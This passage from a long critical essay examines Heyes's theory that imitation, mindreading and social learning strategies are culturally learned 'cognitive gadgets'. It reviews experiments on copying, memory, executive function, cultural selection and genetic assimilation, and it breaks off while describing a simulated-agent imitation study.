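*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) counts at least 26 strategies that researchers have described for learning from others, such as copying the majority or successful people. Many animals also behave in line with such strategies. In *Who Knows?*, Heyes compares these animals to planets, which move in ellipses although only astronomers know the rule.

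One of her examples is an experiment with frog-eating bats. Each bat first learned to find food at a loudspeaker that played one of two sounds, here called A. In the next phase, a loudspeaker playing the other sound, B, also offered food every time. The supply at A stayed the same for some bats and halved for others. Some bats were also accompanied by a bat that had already learned to feed at B.

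| Food at A | Companion feeding at B | Preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | A |
| Half the time | Yes | B |
| Half the time | No | A |

When the experimenters later played B by itself, the two groups with companions were equally likely to approach it, so they had apparently learned the same amount about B. But the bats in the second row found A less attractive, as associative learning predicts when a reward becomes unreliable. This made it look as if the bats copied a companion only when they were dissatisfied with what they had.

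Attention can make people selective in a similar way. A child who watches one adult more than another will learn more from the first, without having decided whom to trust. Rewards can then refine the preference. According to the 2025 study, a general mechanism for learning from reward explains key parts of the known strategies. For example, a girl who has usually done well by copying older children may come to prefer copying them, then switch if younger ones start to do better.

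Heyes thinks that people sometimes follow rules they can state, as a cook does when she waits for blue smoke to rise from the oil before frying. She waits partly because she knows the rule. When such a rule is about learning from others, Heyes calls it an explicitly metacognitive social learning strategy. Metacognition is thinking about thinking, and here the learner thinks about who knows what.

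A rule that people can state has the advantage of drawing on more than one person's experience. A monkey that has recently got more food by watching females will start to watch them more, whereas a person who has heard that crowds are often wrong may stay wary of them even after following a crowd has worked once or twice. Stated rules can also be more specific, such as asking the most respected plant expert about an illness and the most successful boat builder about a hull. But when conditions change, someone who keeps to an inherited rule might go on copying the wrong people for longer than the monkey would.

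### Advice from someone with a motive

Heyes's main evidence that adults use such rules comes from a betting game described in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014). Thirty-two young men took part in pairs, one as player and the other as adviser. The player had to predict whether the next result would be blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which were never better than 75 to 25. The adviser received a tip that was right 80 per cent of the time, and then held up a blue or green card.

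The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, and a smaller one if the player finished with 95 to 110. The player needed more than 65 points to earn any bonus. An adviser who wanted the money therefore had reason to help at first and to mislead the player once the score reached 35. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives, but not what they were.

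Players' choices best fitted a model in which they tracked both how accurate the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. When the researchers occasionally asked whether the adviser was being helpful, misleading or uninformative, players' answers matched the model's estimates. Players gave the advice a weight of 0.39, where 0.5 would mean relying equally on the advice and the pie chart.

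In another version, the adviser wore a blindfold and picked cards from decks that were right either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, so he couldn't intend to help or mislead. Heyes writes that the link between the adviser's incentives and the use of his advice disappeared in this version. But Diaconescu and colleagues found that players still gave the advice a weight of 0.28. The accuracy of the advice also varied differently in the two versions, so intentions alone may not explain the fall in weight.

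The experiment is good evidence that people consider an adviser's motives and can say what they think those motives are. It is weaker evidence that they follow a stated rule such as "copy when the other person means to help". A player could instead adjust his trust gradually as the results came in, and then report how much he trusted the adviser at that moment.

In another study that Heyes cites, people said how confident they were in a first decision before seeing what others had chosen. The less confident they were, the more they used others' choices. This fits a deliberate rule of copying when uncertain, but Baer and Kidd, in *Learning with certainty in childhood*, object that uncertainty can guide learning even in those who can't report it, such as babies and other animals.

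Being able to state a rule may not be enough to make a strategy explicitly metacognitive either. *Development of strategic social information seeking* (2021) points out that a learner can know which people she prefers to copy without understanding why copying them works. A boy might always ask the tallest child, and say so, without knowing that tall children tend to be older and to know more. On this stricter definition, the learner must understand what makes someone a good source. *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* (2022) places the change to explicit reasoning between the ages of four and eight, which fits Heyes's view that younger children's choices need no special rules.

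If people apply such rules by conscious effort, they should copy less selectively when a second task occupies their minds. *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* (2021) tested this with a task in which participants had to keep a successful choice and abandon an unsuccessful one, the pattern Harlow's monkeys learned. Adding the second task made little clear difference. The main task may have been too easy to need much conscious thought, but the result does not strongly support the theory.

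There is also little direct evidence about where people get their rules for copying. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes and her co-authors suggest that babies may inherit a simple, unconscious form of metacognition, and that the explicit form develops mainly through cultural learning. Her argument that people learn copying rules from one another is indirect. People learn other explicit rules about thinking this way, copying rules appear late enough in childhood to be learned the same way, and adults in different cultures seem to copy differently. Researchers have tested the last point most.

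### Copying in different cultures

Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, asked 292 students to design arrowheads on a computer. Participants could change an arrowhead's height, width, thickness, shape and colour, then "hunt" with it for a score of up to 1,000 calories. From the second hunt on, they could instead copy the current design of one of five earlier participants, whose total scores they could see. Higher scores earned more money. Participants played three seasons of 30 hunts, and in the third the best design changed several times without warning.

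In the first two seasons, the odds that students in Chaozhou, a fairly traditional city in southern China, would copy were a little over twice those of British students. Students in Hong Kong and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain copied about as rarely as the British did. In the second season, students who copied more scored higher in all four groups, so those who copied less were giving up money. When the best design began to change, the Chaozhou students copied as often as before but the other three groups copied more, and the gap between the Chaozhou and British students was no longer statistically significant.

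Genes are an unlikely explanation, since Chinese students in different places behaved so differently. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that Western influence had made the Hong Kong and immigrant students less inclined to copy. But the immigrants had lived in Britain for only a year or two, and nearly all came from Shanghai, Beijing or Guangzhou, so they may have copied just as little before they left. Students who described themselves as more individualistic also did not copy less, although the usual contrast between Western individualism and Eastern collectivism suggests they would.

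Heyes also cites a study of Fiji as evidence of cultural variation, because the villagers, unlike Westerners, were less likely to ask advice from people with more schooling. For *On the nature of cultural transmission networks* (2011), Henrich and Broesch asked people in three villages on Yasawa Island whom they would ask about fishing, growing yams or using medicinal plants. Two years earlier, the researchers had asked who was best at these things. Villagers were about ten times as likely to choose someone for fishing advice if they thought that person was among the best spear fishers, and 25 times as likely to choose someone for advice on plants if they thought that person knew the most about them. Their ranking of fishers agreed closely with the weights of more than 1,700 fish.

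Villagers were about 30 times less likely to choose someone with ten years of schooling for fishing advice than a similar person with no schooling. Henrich and Broesch attribute this to children missing time fishing and planting yams while they are at school. Their study had no Western comparison group, and a Westerner who wanted to learn spear fishing might well prefer a fisher to a graduate. The villagers and the Westerner could both be following the rule of asking whoever knows most, even if the most knowledgeable people differ between the two places.

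Children's copying varies between societies too. Van Leeuwen, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *The development of human social learning across seven societies*, showed 605 children aged 4 to 14 a video of a box with three coloured pipes. In the video, three children each dropped a ball down the same pipe and got a toy. A fourth child did the same three times with a second pipe. Nobody used the third. Each child who watched the video then got one ball to use as they liked.

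Most children used a pipe they had seen someone use. How this changed with age depended on the society. In Germany and Indonesia, for instance, older children were more willing to try the third pipe. Among children who copied, the preference for the majority's pipe changed with age in a similar way in every society. It was strongest in the youngest and oldest children and weaker in between.

It is hard to tell from one choice which strategy a child used. As Sibilsky, Colleran and colleagues (2022) note in *Expanding the understanding of majority-bias in children's social learning*, a child who copies one of the four demonstrators at random will pick the majority's pipe three times out of four. They repeated the experiment with 270 children in Vanuatu, where 41 per cent followed the majority, 46 per cent followed the single child and 13 per cent tried the third pipe. The order in which the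 video showed the pipes mattered far more than how many children used each one, since the odds of choosing a pipe were nine times higher if it came first. Only 40 per cent remembered both the pipes and which one more children had used. When Sibilsky and colleagues combined their data with the earlier results and allowed for several possible strategies, they still found a modest dip in majority copying in middle childhood, but the Vanuatu data alone did not show it.

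### Inherited rules or local conditions?

Differences between cultures fit Heyes's theory, but they would also arise if people everywhere learned from their own experience in different surroundings. In the earlier notation, two cultures differ both in *c*, what people do and teach, and in *e*, what happens when someone tries something for herself. Where mistakes do more harm, children could learn to copy more without anyone telling them to. Van Leeuwen and colleagues similarly suggest that relative wealth may protect children in Germany and the Indonesian capital from the harm that exploring can cause.

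Studying migrants could help separate the two explanations. If the children of migrants go to the same schools as their neighbours and face the same incentives, but still copy as their parents do, inheritance from the parents is more likely. If they quickly come to copy like their neighbours, they may be learning from local conditions or local people. In a 2016 study, Alex Mesoudi and colleagues compared British Bangladeshis in London with other Londoners. On several measures of how people see themselves and explain behaviour, the second generation fell between the first generation and people whose families had not migrated. This suggests some influence from parents, though the study did not test whom people copy.

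The evidence supports the claim that copying varies between cultures, but not yet that people learn these differences from others in their culture. A more direct test would be to trace a particular rule from the people who state it to the people who learn it, then check whether the learners copy differently as a result.

### Repeating the list

Researchers have come closer to such a test with strategies for memorising, because schools teach some of them openly. Heyes mentions semantic clustering, or grouping things by meaning, which children can learn by instruction. A child asked to name as many animals as possible can go through the birds first, then the mammals, and will usually think of more animals this way.

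Another is rehearsal, which means repeating things to oneself to remember them. Suppose a girl hears seven words and, after each one, repeats all the words so far. By the end she has said the first word seven times and the last word once. In a list of *n* words, word number *i* gets

*n* − *i* + 1

repetitions. Few people can keep this up as a list grows, but the early words still get the most practice. Psychologists call better memory for the start of a list the primacy effect. People also tend to remember the end of a list well, because the last few items are still fresh in their minds. This is the recency effect, and it needs no rehearsal.

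In 1966 John Flavell and colleagues watched children's lips while the children tried to remember a series of pictures. Few five-year-olds showed signs of rehearsing by repeating the names, but most ten-year-olds did. In a second study, the researchers told six- and seven-year-olds who did not rehearse to do so, and these children then remembered about as much as those who rehearsed unprompted. Once they were free to choose, more than half of them stopped, so most could use the strategy but had not yet made it a habit.

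Daniel Wagner used the primacy effect to test whether the habit depends on age or schooling. In the 1970s he showed people in Yucatán, Mexico, seven picture cards one at a time, laying each face down in a row. He then showed them a copy of one card and asked where its match was. Among townspeople, who had more schooling, older participants remembered more than younger ones and showed a stronger primacy effect. Among villagers with little schooling, adults did hardly better than children. The recency effect was similar in both groups.

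Town life could have caused the difference, so Wagner repeated the test in Morocco with schooled and unschooled people in both towns and villages. The primacy effect grew with age mainly in schooled people, and to a lesser extent in unschooled people in towns. The recency effect again varied little. Schooling seemed to affect what people did to remember the cards, but not how long a memory lasted without effort.

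Wagner also tested students who had spent years memorising the Quran, and they did not show the strong primacy effect seen in pupils at modern schools. Memorising a great deal is evidently not enough to produce a general habit of rehearsal. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later found a more specific benefit among the Vai people of Liberia. People who had studied the Quran were better at learning a list that grew by one word at a time and had to stay in order, which resembles how they had learned scripture. They had no advantage when they could recall the words in any order.

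The primacy effect is an imperfect sign of rehearsal, because monkeys and pigeons also show it under some conditions, and they presumably don't repeat lists to themselves. Families who send their children to school may also differ from those who don't. Frederick Morrison and colleagues addressed this problem in 1995 by comparing North American children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The two groups were almost the same age, but those who started school that year improved more at remembering pictures.

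A small experiment by Jennie Grammer and colleagues (2013) came closer to showing how teachers pass such strategies on. They randomly assigned 54 children aged about seven to science lessons with the same content. In one version, the teacher often asked the children to remember things and talked about how to do it. Those children later used more sophisticated strategies than the others to remember material from the lessons. This suggests that children can pick up ways of memorising from how a teacher talks, even when the lesson is about something else.

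This does not mean that people without schooling have poor memories. When Cole and colleagues read lists of everyday objects to Kpelle farmers in Liberia, those who had not been to school recalled few items and improved little with repetition. They did much better when the same objects appeared in a story. Barbara Rogoff and Kathryn Waddell (1982) asked nine-year-olds to put 20 small objects back where they had been in a model landscape. Mayan children in Guatemala did at least as well as children in Salt Lake City. Some of the Salt Lake City children tried to rehearse the objects' names, which helped little in remembering a scene. Rehearsal is useful for lists of unconnected things, which people have to memorise much more often in school than in most other places.

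### Does school also train executive control?

Schooling may affect more than particular strategies. Psychologists usually treat executive function (the executive control in Heyes's starter kit) as a basic feature of the human mind. In one common test, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to sort the same cards by shape. A child who keeps sorting by colour gets a low score.

In *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (2025), Ivan Kroupin and colleagues argue that tests of executive function measure skills that people acquire mostly in societies with schools. In these tests, a child has to follow arbitrary instructions about things that don't matter to her, which is common in school and rare elsewhere. They compared children aged 5 to 18 in Britain with children in a rural area on the border of Namibia and Angola who had never been to school, and with two groups who had some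 exposure to schooling. Children with little or no schooling performed very differently from the British children, and on some measures did not show the pattern that researchers had taken to be universal.

One objection is that a child who finds a test strange may do badly at it even if her self-control is excellent, and Kroupin and colleagues largely agree. They assume that people everywhere need some form of mental control, and propose that researchers either keep the term "executive control" for that universal capacity or admit that they have been measuring a local set of skills. Their findings therefore show that we can't use the usual tests to determine how much executive control people inherit, not that it is a cognitive gadget.

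Britain and rural southern Africa also differ in wealth, health, toys and screens, among other things, so it is hard to isolate the effect of school. Garvin Brod and colleagues (2017) avoided most of these differences by following German five-year-olds born close to the cut-off date for starting school. Over the next year, those who started school improved more on a test of executive function than those who stayed in kindergarten. The improvement need not have come from a taught rule, because sitting still, waiting for a turn and following instructions give children daily practice in control. Their culture provides this practice, even if each child does the learning herself.

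This is compatible with a study of American twins that attributed almost all the differences in a general factor of executive function to genes. As with reading, we can learn little from such a figure about what would happen without schools.

Children's self-control also depends on what they are used to waiting for. In a 2022 study, Kaichi Yanaoka and colleagues offered children in Japan and the United States a choice between one reward now and two later. Japanese children, who often wait for everyone to be served before eating, waited longer for food than for wrapped gifts. American children, who are used to waiting to open presents, waited longer for gifts. Which group appeared to have more self-control therefore depended on the reward.

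### Passing on a way to sort

Some strategies help people solve a whole class of problems, rather than memorise lists. In 2022 Bill Thompson and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that followed such strategies from one group of learners to the next. It involved 3,450 participants in 20 separate populations, each with 12 generations, or successive sets of participants who could learn from the set before them.

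Participants had to sort a row of objects in as few comparisons as possible, without seeing the number assigned to each object. They could pick any two objects to compare, and the computer swapped them if they were in the wrong order. Because the hidden order changed, remembering a previous answer didn't help. Participants needed an algorithm, a step-by-step method that works for any order.

Participants rediscovered several algorithms that computer scientists already knew. Selection sort is one of the simplest. The sorter compares the object in first place with each of the others in turn, so that the smallest ends up first, then does the same for second place, and so on. With six objects this always takes

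5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15

comparisons, whatever order they start in.

Gnome sort usually takes fewer. The sorter compares neighbours, starting from the left. If they swap, she follows the smaller object leftwards until it meets one that is smaller still, then returns to where she left off. For the hidden order 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, it goes like this:

| Comparison | Result | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
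| 3 and 1 | Swap | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 and 2 | Swap | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 1 and 2 | No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 and 4 | No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 and 5 | No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 and 6 | No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

That is six comparisons instead of 15. The average over all orders of six objects is about 11, provided the sorter never repeats a comparison whose result she knows. But gnome sort is harder to learn by watching. Selection sort goes through the same pairs of positions every time, so a learner can memorise the sequence. In gnome sort, each step depends on the result of the last, so two demonstrations may look quite different.

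In some populations, newcomers learned from randomly assigned demonstrators. In others, they could choose whom to learn from and so favour the more successful demonstrators. People rarely discovered good algorithms in either kind of population. Complex algorithms tended to survive when newcomers could choose, but often died out under random assignment, where populations settled on methods that were less efficient but easier to pass on.

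A simplified calculation shows why choice makes such a difference. Let *p* be the share of people in one generation who use the better algorithm, and *q* the chance that a newcomer who learns from one of them masters it. If newcomers get a demonstrator at random and nobody rediscovers the algorithm, the share in the next generation is

*p*(next) = *qp*

which is always smaller than *p* unless everyone learns perfectly. Now suppose that each newcomer sees the scores of *k* people and learns from the best. She will find a user of the better algorithm unless all *k* of them lack it, so

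*p*(next) = *q*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]

If a fifth of the first generation use the algorithm, *q* is 0.6 and each newcomer has five people to choose from, the shares are:

| Generation | Random demonstrator | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% |
| 4 | 4% | 59% |

When the algorithm is rare, each user passes it on to about *qk* newcomers, or three in this example. It can therefore spread even if most attempts to learn it fail, as long as enough people try to learn from the few who know it.

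The experiment is the clearest demonstration in this area that a strategy for solving problems can outlast the people who discovered it, and that whom people copy affects which strategies last. But choosing whom to copy was easy, because all the participants were adults who could already read instructions and understand a score, and the score measured exactly what they were trying to improve. Outside the experiment, success is often harder to see. Henrich and Broesch note that everyone in a Fijian village can see who brings home the most fish, whereas medicines of all kinds frequently fail, so it is hard to tell a good healer from a lucky one. Selective copying should therefore preserve good ways of fishing more reliably than good ways of treating the sick.

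## Whether cultural selection can build and keep mental abilities

People could learn imitation and mindreading from one another without cultural selection having shaped these abilities. Heyes makes the stronger claim that the abilities work well because better versions spread to more learners than worse ones. This requires that people differ in the mechanism behind an ability, that learners end up resembling the people they learn from, and that people with better versions pass them on to more learners.

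People's mental mechanisms clearly differ, but it is harder to guarantee that children's mechanisms will resemble those of the people they learn from, since each child has to build the mechanism anew. Heyes imagines planting a "reading chip" in every child's brain, and argues that this would make reading more like eye colour but might preserve good versions no better than lessons do. Selection can work on imperfect copies, and repetition makes learning more reliable. If each conversation gave a child a 20 per cent chance of grasping a point, ten conversations would give her an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10). Researchers have not yet measured how reliably children inherit mental mechanisms through culture, and Heyes thinks doing so will take a new kind of research.

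### Counting pupils

Let *n* be the number of people who try to learn a mechanism from each person who has it, and *q* the chance that each of them succeeds. On average, each bearer then produces *nq* new bearers. Version 1 spreads at the expense of version 2 when

*n*₁*q*₁ > *n*₂*q*₂

A cognitive gadget can spread by helping parents survive, if their children learn it, as well as by attracting pupils from other families.

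A method's usefulness affects its spread only if it attracts pupils or helps them learn. Suppose a powerful but difficult method attracts three pupils per bearer, of whom 40 per cent master it, and a cruder method attracts two, of whom 70 per cent master it. The difficult method gains an average of 1.2 new bearers per existing bearer and the cruder one gains 1.4, so the cruder method spreads faster.

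If *p* is the share of people who have version 1, the share after one more round of transmission is

*p*(next) = *n*₁*q*₁*p* / [*n*₁*q*₁*p* + *n*₂*q*₂(1 − *p*)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, let the products be 1.1 and 1.0, and let version 1 start with 1 per cent of the population:

| Rounds of transmission | Share with version 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
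| 75 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

If people pass the mechanism on once per generation, 50 rounds take more than a thousand years. If they pass it on to people their own age every year or two, it could become the majority version within a lifetime or so.

A new version can also die out early through bad luck. If the number of successful pupils per person varies at random around an average of 1.1, a version that starts with one inventor has about an 18 per cent chance of lasting. People would have to invent it five or six times, on average, before it lasted.

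### When people copy how to copy

How readily people learn from others may also be learned from others. In 2006 Stefano Ghirlanda, Magnus Enquist and Mayuko Nakamaru published a mathematical model in which people could copy one another's traits, including how open they were to influence and how persuasive they were. The population came to consist of people who were persuasive but hard to persuade. An open person may copy a closed person's attitude, but a closed person is unlikely to copy an open person's.

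Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) then looked for conditions in which openness could last. It survived better when people needed a long time to acquire the traits that made others want to copy them. People who stopped learning early had little to pass on, so those who were copied successfully had stayed open while they were young.

These models show that learning rules can evolve culturally without genetic change. They provide weaker evidence that cultural selection produces good rules. Conservatism spreads in the 2006 model because people who have it are less likely to replace it, and it would spread even if everyone would be better off being more open-minded.

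### Selection between groups

Heyes thinks that gadgets also spread because they help whole groups. She imagines a population divided into groups X and Y, which differ culturally but not genetically. Some people have an imitation mechanism M, and others have M′, which lets them copy a wider range of the movements used in dancing, stalking animals and throwing spears. M′ is more common in Y. People with M′ cooperate better and are better at preserving hunting and fighting techniques. Groups like Y may therefore gain more members than groups like X, or produce more new groups. Heyes counts both as cultural group selection.

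In a commentary on Heyes's summary of her book, Paul Smaldino and Michael Spivey object that M′ has the advantage everywhere in this example, so it would spread even if the population had no groups. Group selection makes a difference when a trait does worse than its rival inside each group but helps the group as a whole. Suppose that M′ requires long drills, and that people who skip the drills get the same share of the meat and have more time for pupils. Invented numbers show what could happen:

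| Group | Members before | With M′ | Members after | With M′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| Y | 100 | 80 (80%) | 150 | 114 (76%) |
| Both | 200 | 100 (50%) | 250 | 132 (53%) |

M′ becomes less common within each group but more common overall, because Y grows. This can continue only if something keeps the groups different. Heyes's own example includes no such disadvantage to the individual, so ordinary cultural selection is enough to explain it.

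Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, find her use of evolutionary theory confusing in other ways. They think her claim that cultural traits can help people survive and reproduce contradicts her claim that cultural evolution can proceed without affecting genes. The two claims are compatible. If a stronger fishing line saves lives in families with all sorts of genes, the technique spreads and the genes stay as common as before. Their complaint that she does not settle what makes a gadget successful is stronger. Success could mean having more children, gaining more pupils or furthering the group's projects, and these don't always go together. For example, a celibate teacher may have hundreds of pupils, and a style of fighting may win wars while killing the people who know it best.

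The history of writing is a problem for cultural group selection. Morin (2019), in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, notes that at most four civilisations invented writing independently. The Egyptian, Sumerian and Maya civilisations have disappeared. China's has endured, but most people who can read today do not speak Chinese. The alphabet, which originated in Egypt, spread to peoples who had no ties to the pharaohs, and the fall of Egypt did not stop it. Whole societies also did not usually take up reading together.

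Heyes could answer that prehistoric groups were more separate than literate ones. Morin doubts it, because people have probably always married outside their own groups and taken their languages and customs with them. Heyes could also widen "group selection" to include one group's copying of another, but then the term would cover almost any spread of ideas. Another commentator on her summary, Marco Del Giudice, doubts that there was enough time for selection between groups, because groups last much longer than people. If groups split every 200 years, 50 rounds of selection would take 10,000 years.

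These objections weaken the case for group selection much more than they weaken Heyes's central idea. Reading could have spread from person to person because literate people had more pupils, whatever happened to their empires. But if she gives up group selection, she can't explain the spread of imitation or mindreading by their benefits to the group. She would have to show that people who were better at these skills passed them on to more learners.

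### Improvement without selection

A trait can also become common because learners keep changing it in the same direction, which Morin calls transformation. Suppose that 10 per cent of people taught an old method end up using a new one because it comes more naturally, while only 2 per cent of those taught the new method return to the old one. Even if each user of either method has the same number of pupils, the new method will go from 1 per cent of the population to about 60 per cent in ten rounds of teaching, and will settle at 83 per cent.

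Something like this happens in zebra finches. Males learn their song from older males, and one that grows up alone sings an abnormal song. In an experiment Morin cites, Olga Fehér and colleagues (2009) had young finches learn from such a bird, then had other finches learn from those. Within three or four generations the song was close to that of wild finches, because each generation of learners had altered it in a similar way. The birds learned the song socially, but its normal form came from biases they shared and had presumably inherited.

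Human learners can also improve things on purpose. Some researchers have argued that people could develop good canoes by copying successful ones, with little understanding of why they float. Morin replies that insight must play a part, because nobody tries to build a canoe out of stone or with a hole in the middle. Writing systems, too, are usually the creation of a few people. Morin therefore thinks Heyes is too quick to dismiss invention as a source of mental mechanisms.

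Heyes argues for cultural selection mainly by elimination. She recognises three processes that can make a species-wide trait suit its purpose: intelligent design, genetic selection and cultural selection. Design helps to explain reading, but it is hard to believe that anyone designed imitation or mindreading. She thinks the psychological evidence also counts against genetic selection as their main source, which leaves cultural selection.

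This argument works only if the list is complete, but the list leaves out transformation. Children may reshape what they receive until it works, without selection between versions and without anyone intending the result. For instance, a baby's links between sights and movements become accurate because of what she sees while she moves. In that case, general learning, which genes provide, and whatever arranges the right experience would mostly explain why the ability works.

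The psychologist Lindsey Powell makes the related suggestion in her commentary that imitation may be a "cultural starting point", even if children learn it as Heyes describes. Imitation would then have made later gadgets possible, although selection had not favoured it for helping people pass on culture. Heyes finds the idea very interesting and hopes that others will test it with models and historical data. She admits that her book contains relatively little about how gadgets evolve.

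Skills that only some people have may be the best place to look for cultural selection of mental abilities. Heyes agrees that the mental mechanisms behind chess, lace-making and calculating with an abacus can be gadgets too. Researchers could follow rival methods of teaching the abacus, count how many pupils each method attracts and how many of them master the skill, and check whether pupils alter what they were taught. The experiment with sorting methods did much of this in a laboratory, though only with adults.

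### Bows, arms and minds

Heyes expects gadgets to change quickly, as fashions and tools often do. Brown argues in *Is cultural evolution always fast?* that Heyes confuses how people inherit a trait with how easily they can improve it. She compares the bow and arrow with the human forearm. Both have many parts that must work together, so changing one can spoil the rest. But a bow-maker can see how the parts fit, try a new kind of wood, adjust the string to suit it and learn from failures. He can make dozens of bows in his life and copy a rival's design at any time. Genetic mutations occur regardless of what would improve the arm. One that shortened a single bone would probably make the arm worse unless other parts changed too.

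Brown says gadgets are more like arms. People can't see the mechanisms in their own heads, and have only a rough idea of what improves them. A cricketer knows which exercises help his batting but not why, so he can't easily design better ones. Communities value dancing for its own sake and for bringing people together, so they might never notice if a change to their dances made children worse at imitating. An adult also can't scrap a mental mechanism and build a new one, as a bow-maker can with a bow, so most big improvements would have to reach people in childhood.

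Brown suggests that Heyes could reply by denying that the parts of a gadget depend so heavily on one another, though she thinks this reply would have serious drawbacks. The denial is fairly plausible for imitation. A short course of training can reverse the link between seeing one finger move and moving the same finger, which suggests that people can change some links without rebuilding the whole mechanism. People can also redesign the parts of a gadget that lie outside the head. For example, King Sejong did not need to know how the brain reads to create an alphabet that was easier to learn.

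But adding a dance step to the movements someone can copy does not give them a better way of copying. Many of Heyes's examples of rapid change are of this kind, such as new rituals or changes in who the local experts are. The rapid changes are mostly in what people use the mechanism for.

Brown does not claim to have refuted the gadget hypothesis, because slow evolution can still produce complex things such as the forearm. But her argument does weaken Heyes's explanation of why gadgets are still culturally inherited.

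### When a gadget might become an instinct

Learning takes time and can go wrong. If an ability is useful in every generation, people whose genes let them acquire it with less experience should have an advantage, and over time the ability may need less learning. Biologists call this genetic assimilation, and closely related ideas are called the Baldwin effect.

Learning could also explain how complex instincts evolved. The philosopher Papineau notes that a complex innate ability needs many genes, and that it is often hard to see how these evolved. If each gene were useless without the others, selection could not favour them one at a time. But if people already learn the ability, any gene that shortens the learning is useful straight away.

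In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated how learning affects genetic evolution. Each organism had 20 connections, and only one of about a million possible combinations of settings was useful. Genes fixed some connections and left others to be set by trial and error. Organisms that found the right combination sooner had more offspring, so genes for the correct settings spread. Many connections nevertheless stayed open to learning, because once organisms could learn quickly, learning even faster gave them little advantage.

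Heyes argues that gadgets resist assimilation because they have to keep up with a changing culture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inborn response raises its bearers' reproduction by 2 per cent in generations when it is right and lowers it by 20 per cent when it is wrong. In the long run it will spread only if it is right in more than about 92 per cent of generations. An inborn interest in faces could easily be right that often, but an inborn belief that old men know most about fishing probably could not. Heyes also looked for signs of assimilation, such as faster learning under natural conditions than unnatural ones, and found none.

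Eva Jablonka, Simona Ginsburg and Daniel Dor reply that genes could help with the parts that stay the same. Dances change, but being able to copy an unfamiliar dance is useful in any culture. Assimilation can also be partial, and can even make a trait more flexible, much as the inherited shape of the human hand lets people use many tools. If selection had favoured flexible imitation, people might learn natural and unnatural tasks equally well. Heyes's failure to find a difference is therefore only weak evidence that assimilation did not occur.

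Twin studies do not settle the matter either, because an ability can be heritable without being an instinct, as reading is. Del Giudice pointed out that Heyes had misreported a study of two-year-olds, which estimated the heritability of imitation at 30 per cent, and that another study had estimated it at 45 per cent. Heyes accepted the correction.

### Genes that shape the learning

In *Sinking In*, Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) accept that learned responses have acquired a genetic basis, but argue that this happens mostly at the periphery of the mind, in the processes that supply information to learning and reasoning or turn the results into action, as a scanner and a printer do for a computer. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of the Baldwin effect in general.

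Fear of snakes is one example that Heyes and colleagues use. Some psychologists think that the fear system is biased, so that people learn to fear snakes faster than harmless things. *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (Sotala, 2020) summarises the alternative, that people inherit a tendency to pay extra attention to animals such as snakes and come to fear them through ordinary learning. Heyes and colleagues similarly argue that genetic evolution has adapted how people hear and produce speech but has not given them a universal grammar. They also argue that people have no innate module for imitation, but inherit a stronger social motivation that makes them attend more to what others do.

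Assimilation may not stop there. In *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020) found in simulations that selection tended to make innate the parts of a trait that mattered most, were hardest to learn, or were needed for other parts. Attention to other people fits this description, since so much later learning depends on it. But so might the ability to represent someone else's belief, which is useful and hard to learn. However, cultural inheritance could slow or even reverse the genetic change in these simulations, which supports Heyes's view that less needs to be inherited genetically when a culture teaches well.

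Tramacere and Mafessoni (2023), in *Cognitive Twists*, propose a mixed account in which some human abilities are learned but depend on mechanisms that evolved genetically for learning them. Their examples include vocal imitation, and they cite genetic changes in the brain circuits that match perception to action. Jablonka and her co-authors similarly argue that because the mouth, larynx and breathing muscles have adapted to speech, the brain systems that control them probably have too. Heyes accepts that the body has adapted to speech but thinks cultural selection could have shaped how the brain processes language.

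These views are closer than the words "gadget" and "instinct" suggest. Sperber argues that most human skills lie between the two, because a general learning process can start with assumptions suited to a particular task. Heyes agrees that the terms mark the ends of a continuum, and places imitation and mindreading near the gadget end. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she similarly divides the ability to follow social norms into an automatic part, which uses inherited processes that also serve many other purposes, and an explicit part, which is a gadget that children build through social interaction.

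She complains that advocates of mixed accounts seldom explain how to measure what genes and culture each contribute. One test would be to give babies equal practice at matching a movement they see and at responding with a different one, make sure they pay equal attention to both tasks, and check whether they learn matching more easily. If they did, that would suggest that the learning itself is specialised. A human gene variant that made it easier to learn to copy sounds, without improving learning in general, would support Tramacere and Mafessoni's view. If the variant only sharpened hearing or gave finer control of the voice, it would fit what Heyes and her colleagues say about the periphery.

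## A simulated agent that learned to imitate

Because researchers decide what a simulated agent starts with, they can remove its initial biases one at a time to find out which ones it needs in order to imitate. They can't do this with a baby's inherited biases. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such an agent to test whether the ability to learn from an expert could be a cognitive gadget. They published a revised account as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

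### A hidden order

The agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional world that contained several coloured spheres. It earned points by repeatedly visiting the spheres in a particular order, but nothing in the world showed the order. The first sphere always earned a point. After that, each correct sphere earned a point and each wrong one lost the agent a point. The order and the positions of the spheres changed with every episode, which lasted 1,800 time steps.

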